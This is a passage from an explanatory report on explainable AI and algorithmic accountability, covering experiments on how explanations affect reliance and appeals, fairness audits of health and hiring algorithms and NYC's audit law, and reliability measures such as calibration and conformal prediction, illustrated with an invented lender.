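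Some studies can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct, as the researchers acknowledge. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the system more often will improve their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content.

### The average over a hundred experiments

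*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, it expressed each one as a difference in average performance divided by the spread in individual performance.

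On this scale, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, a fairly large effect. But they did 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does. Neither explanations nor information about the system's confidence made a significant difference.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered more. In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations are likely to be most useful to people who could almost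 do the task well without them.

A trial with 50 American physicians, published in 2024, had a similar result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. The language model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

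The finding about explanations is an average, so it could hide opposite effects. An explanation might help radiologists with a difficult scan but mislead volunteers about a hotel review, and the two effects would cancel out. Vaccaro and colleagues think such interactions probably exist but had too few studies to detect them. Results varied greatly between experiments, and differences in tasks and participants explain only part of the variation. Still, the 370 results show no sign that explanations improve decisions in general.

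### Explanations written by language models

Most of these experiments used weights, highlighted images or attribution scores. Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, more like those a colleague would give. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that practitioners need explanations like these. A nurse told to change a dose gains little from learning that kidney function contributed +0.15. She wants to know why the change makes medical sense. Their proposal rests partly on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. Such interviews can show that people have this need, but not whether a fluent explanation improves decisions.

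The experiments so far suggest that fluent explanations mainly make people more likely to agree with a system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice, with or without a plain-language explanation, from a system that combined several kinds of data. When the advice was correct, explanations raised the share of people following it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that may be due to chance. There was no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

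The paper nevertheless reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. Both statements are true because most of the gain came from people following correct advice. Suppose loan officers behaved like these participants and the lender's system were right about 80 applications in 100. They would follow correct advice or override wrong advice in about 64 cases without explanations (0.699 × 80 + 0.400 × 20) and 67 with them. If the system were right about only 20 in 100, those figures would be 46 and 45. So the same explanations can seem to improve decisions or not, depending on how often the system errs, even though nobody gets better at spotting its errors. A study should therefore report results for correct and incorrect advice separately.

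Other experiments had similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Citing sources reduced over-reliance, and so did contradictions within the explanations of wrong answers. People can check a source, and they can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

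Attempts to reduce over-reliance can also make people too cautious. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomised experiment with 400 people who solved logic problems or estimated quantities from images. The experiment tested a permanent warning about relying on the model, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also ignored more good advice. Questions that prompt people to reason about an answer seem more promising. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that such questions made people better at recognising flawed claims.

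*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that research on physicians who use language models mostly concerns whether the diagnoses are correct, and neglects how the accompanying explanations influence the physicians. The results so far are a reason for the lender to be careful about giving its loan officers a language model's justification for each recommendation. Something they can check, such as a link to the record of the missed payment, would be better.

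### Explanations and appeals

People affected by a decision usually can't follow or override it, but they can accept or contest it. Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third no explanation. In this report's terms, the first is a simple mechanism explanation and the second a reason explanation. A ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reported the results on 10 November 2026. All the scales run to seven points.

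| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable ("cognitive trust") | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process ("affective trust") | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are substantial changes for a few lines of text. If the scales start at 1, as is usual, their midpoint is 4, so people who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing and had rather little emotional confidence in the process. The researchers think that explanations work by making the process seem fair. A feeling of being respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. That share comes from a statistical analysis of people's answers, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because people who trusted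 the court more for some other reason might also have reported feeling more respected.

One strength of the Dublin study is that it gave every participant the same unfavourable outcome, so differences in outcome could not affect their ratings. Outcomes did affect ratings in an online experiment that Pfeuffer reports, in which 929 people judged AI systems that allocate resources. The researchers varied how transparent the system was and whether the outcome was favourable. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people considered the system fair, trusted it and would accept it. Ratings of fairness therefore partly reflect whether people got what they wanted. The Dublin results also fit earlier experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, who found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people considered imaginary AI judges less fair than human judges, but that a hearing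 and a decision people could interpret narrowed the gap.

It is less clear whether a fall in appeals is good. Appeals take time and money, and some people who were correctly ruled against would be better off accepting the decision. An explanation that shows them this helps them. But appeals also correct mistakes. The Dublin study didn't vary whether the ruling was right, so we can't tell whether people gave up hopeless appeals or good ones.

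Suppose, as an invented example, that a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and that people appeal half of the wrong rulings and half of the correct ones.

| | Appeals against sound rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 500 |
| A reassuring explanation | 360 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 400 |
| An informative explanation | 270 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 340 |

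Both explanations reduce the total number of appeals, so a court that counted only appeals would consider either one an improvement. But the reassuring explanation stops 10 people from challenging a wrong ruling, while the informative one leads 20 more people to challenge one.

The Dublin results weakly suggest that reassurance explains much of the effect. A general account of how the AI works contains no information about whether a person's own ruling was correct, yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for the account of the recommendation. People might reasonably infer from the general account that such systems seldom err. But if the effect came mainly from learning about one's own case, the difference between the two would probably be larger.

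People who value appeals for other reasons may judge the result differently. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) examines several theories of why litigants should be able to contest a court's use of AI. On a utilitarian view, appeals are mainly for correcting errors, so the 40 and 70 in the example matter most. Rights-based views, including those based on dignity, give people a claim to challenge even a correct decision. On these views, a person who understands a ruling and decides not to appeal loses nothing, but one who gives up an appeal because the court's letter was polite arguably does. Relational theories emphasise how an authority treats people, and the importance of respect in the Dublin study gives them some support, although a court can write respectfully to someone it has wronged.

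A better experiment would put a detectable mistake in half of the rulings, such as someone else's conviction, and test whether explanations make the people who receive those rulings more likely to appeal. The lender could do the same with missed payments in a trial using invented files. Researchers could also give some people a false explanation to see whether its content matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a check in ten cases, in which researchers shuffled the attribution scores between features and showed the result to clinicians without telling them about the change.

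Tests of this kind are rare in the justice system. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of UK evidence, found that evaluations often cover efficiency and how well a tool performs its task, but give much less attention to fairness, people's comprehension and the legitimacy of the procedure.

### What people say they want

Surveys almost always find support for explanations. *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know* (Hale, November 2026) covered a report that the public wants more insight into how governments use AI. Few people are likely to want less. It is harder to determine what they would give up for more insight, and some researchers have asked people to choose between an accurate system and one that can explain itself.

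The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute used citizens' juries when preparing their guidance. A citizens' jury brings together people from different backgrounds, who spend several days hearing from experts and discussing a public policy question. These jurors considered cases from healthcare, hiring and criminal justice, and van der Veer and colleagues later published an analysis. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the jurors considered accuracy more important than explanation in healthcare, but not in hiring or criminal justice.

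This distinction seems sensible because doctors and patients generally want the same result, while lenders and applicants may not. Job applicants also don't necessarily benefit when software gets better at finding the candidates an employer wants. They may need the reasons for a rejection to challenge it or try again elsewhere.

Nussberger and colleagues (2022) reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Their participants wanted explanations most when the stakes were high and resources were scarce, but in those same conditions they prioritized accuracy if they had to choose between the two. The juries' preferences depended more on the type of decision. Unlike survey respondents, jurors had days to think about who benefits from accuracy in each case, and some respondents might change their minds after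 a similar discussion.

Woodruff and colleagues held five three-hour workshops, each with 12 people, in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. Participants compared systems for stroke diagnosis, job applicant screening, credit scoring and law enforcement. Some systems were more accurate, while others offered explanations, a right of appeal or outside oversight. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks and applying rigid criteria but largely incapable of making subjective or morally complex judgments.

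They also wanted what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. None of the usual explanations provides this. Suppose the loan applicant missed her payment because she was in hospital. Even if the lender's letter is accurate and easy to understand, she will want to talk to somebody who can take the hospital stay into account. With 60 participants, the workshops can't show how common this wish is, but they revealed a demand that a survey with fixed answers could have missed.

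Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people also need to know why a system is justified in what it does. People tend to treat automated systems as agents with purposes, so a list of features doesn't answer their main question. For the loan applicant, a justification would have to include evidence that missed payments predict default and that the score works for people like her. So if she asked for a reason, she would be asking for reliability and impact figures.

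Hypothetical choices can show which considerations matter to people and how this varies between settings, but they are less useful for predicting what people will do. Someone who favours accuracy when choosing a system for society may feel differently after it refuses her a loan. Woodruff and colleagues point out that most participants didn't regard the scenarios as common in their daily lives, and might have reacted differently to familiar ones.

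The choices may also be unrealistic. Woodruff and colleagues exaggerated some of the differences between systems to stimulate discussion, as the researchers behind the UK juries had done. Several studies cited by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complicated ones, so a lender may not have to choose. People who choose the explainable system presumably expect its explanations to help someone notice when it is wrong, but the experiments with apartment prices and chest X-rays give them little reason to count on that.

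## Social impact: audits of systems in use

Experiments with volunteers show how people respond to explanations, but researchers need records of real decisions to find out how a system affects the people it judges. For the invented lender, an impact explanation has to establish who gets loans, who is harmed by the formula's mistakes, and what would have happened without the formula. Suppose loan officers deciding by hand had approved 55% of group A and 33% of group B, a ratio of 0.60. The formula's ratio of 0.70 would then be an improvement, though the remaining gap would still need explaining.

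An organisation can satisfy the ICO's guidance without any of this, because the guidance is mainly about showing forethought. The lender could truthfully report that it had consulted a migrants' charity and removed nationality from its form. That would show, at most, that the lender hadn't been careless. The report would be just as true if the lender's ratio were 0.98, so nobody could use it to tell a harmful system from a harmless one.

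The regulator holds its own work to a somewhat higher standard. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of new guidance, tries to separate the effects of the guidance from those of the law behind it. It is still a forecast, which the ICO plans to follow up with measurements.

### An audit of the lender

An auditor starts by choosing the groups to compare. She notices that each year at an address earns 2 points, and that people who have just moved to the country can't have many of these points. She therefore defines group B as applicants who arrived in the past five years and group A as everyone else.

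The lender's form doesn't ask when people arrived. She could guess from names or postcodes, but wrong guesses would distort the comparison, so she writes to the applicants. She can place 1,000 people in each group, and another 200 don't reply. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, use a simple formula to show how much missing answers could matter:

selected / (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

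Group B's approval rate is at least 420/1,200, or 35%, and at most 620/1,200, or 52%. Group A's rate is 60%, so the ratio of the two rates is between 0.58 and 0.86. The limits assume that all 200 belong to group B and that the lender refused all of them, for the lower limit, or approved all of them, for the upper, which is unlikely. The lender knows how many of the 200 it approved, so she can narrow the range.

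She then compares selection rates. Among the people who replied, the ratio is 0.70, below the four-fifths (0.80) that American employment guidelines generally treat as evidence of adverse impact. The agency behind those guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), calls this "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio can also arise by chance, so she calculates:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

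Here s_A and s_B are the selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined, 0.51. This gives a z of about 8. Chance alone would produce a z above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about one time in twenty. If the lender had approved six of ten applicants in one group and four of ten in the other, the ratio of selection rates would be lower (0.67), but z would be only 0.9.

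To compare errors, she needs to know whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose the lender extends its experiment to group B, lending to every applicant, and gets these results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who defaulted | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Repayers the formula would have refused | 280 of 800 (35%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |
| Defaulters among those the formula would have approved | 80 of 600 (13%) | 60 of 420 (14%) |

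Recent migrants who would have repaid are far more likely to be refused than other applicants who would have repaid. A lender that looked only at its usual borrowers would see almost equal default rates and might conclude that it treated the groups alike. The dispute over COMPAS, an American risk score for reoffending, was about which of these comparisons matters. A lender can estimate mistaken refusals more cheaply by lending to a small random sample of the people its formula refuses.

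Next she checks what the target variable measures. The lender wants to avoid losing money, but suppose it records a default whenever a payment is 30 days late. If 60 of the 200 recorded defaulters in group B paid late because they were waiting for a bank account, and then paid in full, the lender has been counting good customers as bad ones.

Finally, she looks for a cause by rerunning the formula as if everybody had spent five years at their address. It now approves 540 people in group A and 510 in group B. The ratio rises to 0.94, so most of the gap comes from length of residence. The lender may reply that long residence predicts repayment. She can test this by comparing repayment among people who have the same income and payment record but have lived at their address for different lengths of time. She can also check whether something else, such as a history of paying rent, would predict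 repayment as well with a smaller gap between the groups.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known audit, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), found a problem in the target variable of commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The sample was nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra care programme automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

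The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. But Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Diagnoses depend partly on access to doctors, but the researchers also found more signs of uncontrolled illness among Black patients.

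The software had learned to predict the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Healthcare Dive reports that average spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year less than on white patients. Because of unequal access to care, Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, so they received lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

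The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health. This reduced bias by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, or 86% according to the business school Chicago Booth, and did not require making the model more accurate or easier to read.

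Ordinary checks of reliability could have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional evaluation as a reliable measure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for both races. A patient who asked why she had missed out could have received an accurate reason, that her expected costs were too low, without learning that cost was a poor measure of her health.

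Later work has tried to find such faults earlier. The method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* identified the distorted cost target using data from 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available records. It compared cost with other targets, such as the number of active chronic conditions, so someone still had to think of those alternatives and collect data on them.

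### Four million job applications

Auditors rarely get data from several employers at once. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by the company pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the client's current employees played from how random people in the pymetrics database played.

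The models recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants per position. The researchers treated the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, because positions attracted 2,404 applications on average and employers couldn't have reviewed them all by hand.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to white applicants | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
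| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The pooled ratios all pass the four-fifths test, as researchers from pymetrics had reported. But American guidelines apply the test to each job, and pooling can hide large differences between jobs. Suppose one model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and another model does the reverse for a second job. The pooled ratio is 1, although each job has a ratio of 0.67.

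A position counted as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The figures in the table also correct for positions that would fail by chance when hundreds are tested. Without this correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6%. About a quarter of their applications went to positions with adverse impact. If every group applying to those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have been recommended.

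About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with too little data. They think they have therefore undercounted the affected applications and positions. People who report their race may also differ from those who don't.

The company aimed to remove bias from each model, and a study it funded had examined seven models and found that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. An accurate statement of these precautions could still have left applicants unaware of the bias. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased, and the games don't overtly contain demographic information. Other tools may have different biases. For example, the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested on matched CVs favoured Black candidates.

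The data also show that when many employers use the same supplier, more applicants are rejected everywhere they apply. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants, they both reject 16% of the people who apply to both if their decisions are independent, but 40% if they use the same model. Among applicants to four pymetrics positions, 10% received no recommendation. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, independent decisions would give about 3%. By contrast, in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions.

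Bommasani and colleagues then tested 495 of the models on 939 real applicants. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants who applied only to jobs connected to the ones they had chosen would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

This is strong evidence about who got which outcome from one supplier. It can't show who was wrongly rejected, because the researchers had no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the work. They also couldn't try another selection method on the same people. Their closest comparison is the experiment with invented applications, but it mostly involved different employers and jobs, and some of those employers used algorithms too.

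### What disclosure rules produced

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The audits must report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum for those ratios.

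Five months later, 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, which covers software only if employers rely on it alone, give it more weight than any other factor or use it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit. An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it, because doing so could invite a discrimination claim.

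Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits by November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. Both results can be true because one audit contains many ratios.

The audits were also poor evidence. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Where Gerchick and colleagues could calculate limits like those for the lender, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure fell to 28% if they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. Some auditors had tested software on randomly generated scores. An employer could also post an audit that pooled data from several companies and included little or no data from that employer. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's official example also seems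 to merge positions and employers. The same kind of merging made the differences at pymetrics disappear.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

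The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of a firm that conducts these audits. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints. One likely reason is that candidates can't complain about software they don't know an employer has used. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities.

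Canada's federal directive requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before using an automated system. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the planned system to one of four impact levels. Readers can learn what a department intends to automate, which harms it foresees and which safeguards it promises. But answers written before launch can't include selection rates or error rates from actual use, so readers need later updates or a separate audit for those.

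In Britain, the ICO's recruitment report of March 2026 relied on employers that agreed to talk to the regulator, which stresses that the report wasn't an audit. It is better evidence of what employers do than of what happens to candidates. The ICO told employers to expand their monitoring for bias and to apply human review to everyone at the same stage. Otherwise, one candidate might get a second look while another with the same score does not. By the day of publication, 16 companies had acted on the recommendations, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026).

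Employers might not monitor decisions they class as "decision support". In its draft assessment, the ICO cites a survey in which only 1% of British businesses, and 10% of large ones, reported making solely automated decisions in 2024.

### What selection rates miss

Selection rates can improve without anyone being better off. Suppose recent migrants hear that the lender tends to refuse them, and 300 of the 580 people in group B it would have refused stop applying. The lender now approves 420 of 700 applicants, or 60%. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 1.00, although no more people in group B receive loans. To notice this, an auditor would have to track the number of applications and talk to people who didn't apply.

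Appeals can also hide a difference between groups. If all the refused applicants who would have repaid appealed and won, the lender would end up approving 880 people in group A and 860 in group B, a ratio of 0.98. But this would have taken 440 appeals in group B, compared with 280 in group A. The applicants who appealed would have spent time collecting documents and waiting for money, and some would have missed the purchase they wanted the loan for. An audit should therefore count first and final decisions separately, and record how long the appeals took.

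Decisions also affect the data used to train later systems. The lender would have no repayment records for the 440 recent migrants it wrongly refused, so a new formula trained on its data might repeat the mistake. In hiring, Bommasani and colleagues point out that repeated rejection may discourage people from looking for work, and that long unemployment can make future interviews less likely. A later model might then score candidates lower for a gap in their CV that an earlier model helped to cause.

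### Who gets a useful explanation

Explanations can also serve some groups better than others. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group and who both get a loan. The explanation for one puts more weight on debt, and the other more on income. Comparing selection rates would not detect a problem because both applicants were approved, but the model may be using group membership to produce different scores that both pass.

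The explanation method could also cause the difference. Suppose the average time at an address is seven years in group A and two in group B, and the lender compares each applicant with the average for their own group. An applicant with five years at an address would get an attribution score of −4 for that feature in group A and +6 in group B. The formula treats two such applicants identically, but the one in group A learns that a short stay counted against her, and the one in group B learns that a long stay helped him.

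Faithfulness can also differ between groups. Popoola and Sheppard cite earlier research that found poorer explanations for demographic minorities. This can easily happen when a lender explains a neural network with a simpler model that imitates it. If 90% of applicants are established residents and 10% are recent migrants, the simpler model could match the network for 97% of residents but only 77% of migrants, and still match it for 95% of applicants overall. The lender should report the rate for each group separately.

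An accurate explanation may still be less useful to one group than to another. Recent migrants are more likely to hear that they haven't lived at their address long enough, and they can only wait. Some may also struggle with the language of the letter. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" for an equal ability to understand and act on explanations, and report that no existing metric measures it. An auditor could start by asking refused applicants in both groups what they would need to change, then checking a year later how many in each group had obtained a loan.

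## Reliability: validation studies and performance after deployment

A lender that treats established residents and recent migrants alike may still be wrong about many people in both groups. A reliability explanation should therefore report several measures of error, how the system behaves when conditions change, and when it should not be used. The ICO suggests organisations can also compare the system with other systems or with human decision-makers.

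### Measuring errors

When the lender lent to everyone in group A as an experiment, it got these results.

| | Formula would have refused | Formula would have approved |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 120 | 80 |
| Repaid | 280 | 520 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, here (120 + 520)/1,000, or 64%. The lender could have reached 80% by approving everyone, because 800 people repaid, but it would have caught no defaulters. Accuracy by itself is therefore a poor guide when the predicted outcome is uncommon.

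Sensitivity, the share of defaulters whom the formula catches, is 100% minus the false negative rate, here 60%. Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate, here 65%. Raising the pass mark to 70 would increase sensitivity and reduce specificity, so a lender that reports only one of them can make that figure as high as it likes by moving the pass mark. Regulators also confuse these measures. The ICO's guidance gives "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives" as an example, but precision is the share of flags that are right (here 30%), and a system usually gains precision by flagging fewer people, which makes it miss more cases.

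Sensitivity and specificity depend on the pass mark, but the area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank people at any pass mark. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen repayer. Suppose two defaulters scored 51 and 63, and three repayers scored 58, 66 and 80. Of the six possible pairs, only the defaulter with 63 and the repayer with 58 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

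The lender could test the system under changed conditions by running it on records from the last recession, or on files with typical mistakes. Typing an income of 4 instead of 40, for example, would cut an applicant's score from 51 to 15. The lender might also decide not to use the formula for files unlike any in its records, such as the one with an income of 5 and 25 years at the same address, which passes with a score of 60.

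### When 10% turns out to be 18%

A system can rank people well and still give everyone the wrong probability. If the lender doubled every predicted risk of default, the order of the applicants and the AUC would stay the same. Evaluators therefore have to check calibration separately, by grouping people with similar predictions and comparing those predictions with the outcomes. In the band from 60 to 69, 36 of 200 borrowers defaulted against a predicted 20, a gap of 8 percentage points. With so few borrowers, the underlying default rate could plausibly be between 13% and 23%.

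The gap matters because the lender uses the prediction to decide whom to lend to. Suppose it earns 500 on each repaid loan and loses 4,000 on each default. At a default rate of 10%, it makes an average of 50 per loan (0.90 × 500 − 0.10 × 4,000). At 18%, it loses an average of 310 per loan.

One possible cause is a worsening economy, which should also raise defaults in the higher bands. The lender may also now record a default after 30 days instead of 90, in which case recounting under the old definition should close the gap. Applicants may have learned which answers help and started exaggerating their years at an address. The earlier borrowers may also have been a select group, because loan officers turned away people who looked risky for reasons that aren't on the form.

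The lender should find the cause before deciding whether to relabel the band as 18%. Suppose 50 of the 200 borrowers came through a new broker and 21 of them defaulted, while 15 of the other 150 did. The old prediction of 10% is still right for the 150, but the default rate among the broker's customers is 42%. A new figure of 18% would match the band as a whole, but it would overstate the risk for the 150 and understate it for the broker's customers.

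### A guarantee for a single output

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee that the set will contain the true answer at least, say, 90% of the time. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a widely used version that keeps some data out of training. If the lender had a model that predicted each applicant's probability of default, it could apply this version as follows.

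1. Set aside n past borrowers whose records played no part in training the model. Here n is 99.
2. Give each of them a mismatch score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. A borrower with a predicted 10% risk gets 0.10 if she repaid and 0.90 if she defaulted.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, here 0.1. Sort the mismatch scores and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.75.
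4. For a new applicant, list every outcome whose mismatch score would be 0.75 or less.

An applicant with a 10% risk gets the answer "repay", because "default" would have a mismatch score of 0.90. An applicant with a 40% risk gets "repay or default", because the two outcomes have scores of 0.40 and 0.60. If Y is the true outcome and C(X) is the set of outcomes listed for an applicant with file X, the guarantee is:

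P[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model will output "repay or default" more often. The method needs only one assumption, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls exchangeability: the new applicant and the 99 past borrowers were equally likely to arrive in any order. Her mismatch score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A recession or a new broker breaks the assumption. If all 99 past borrowers had passed the formula, the guarantee wouldn't extend to people the formula refuses.

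Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all applicants. If nine in ten applicants are established residents and the rest are recent migrants, the lender could be right about 94% of residents and only 54% of migrants and still reach 90% overall. The average also includes vague answers. If 40 applicants in 100 get "repay or default", which is always right, all ten permitted errors can fall on the other 60, making one in six of the definite answers wrong. Finally, the guarantee averages over possible choices of the 99 past borrowers. With one particular set of 99, the true figure would usually be between 83% and 95%.

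A guarantee for each individual would be better, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact one is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) states that when features vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee would have to give trivial answers. For the lender, that would mean something like "repay or default" for everybody. Barber and colleagues therefore look for weaker guarantees that are still useful. For example, the lender could run the procedure separately for recent migrants, which would guarantee 90% on average within that group but not for any one migrant.

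### Where the test cases come from

All these figures depend on which cases the tester used. The table shows the main options.

| Validation | What the lender does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Tests the model on past borrowers left out of training | Changes since then, and quirks in the lender's own records |
| New site | Tests it on another lender's borrowers | Conditions at a third lender |
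| Prospective study | Fixes the model, then scores new applicants as they arrive | What would have happened without the model |
| Randomised trial | Uses the model for a random half of applicants and the old method for the rest | Harms that are rare or slow to appear |
| Monitoring in use | Compares predictions with outcomes every month | Problems that take longer to show, since defaults can take a year or more |

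Testing a model on data held out from training does not require anyone to understand how the model works. Huang and Grote explain that the error measured this way is a reliable estimate of error in use if there are enough test cases and future cases come from the same distribution. They note that models often do very well in training and then fail in real settings, because the distribution has changed or because the models relied on misleading patterns in the old data.

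### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind involved a model that warned hospital staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

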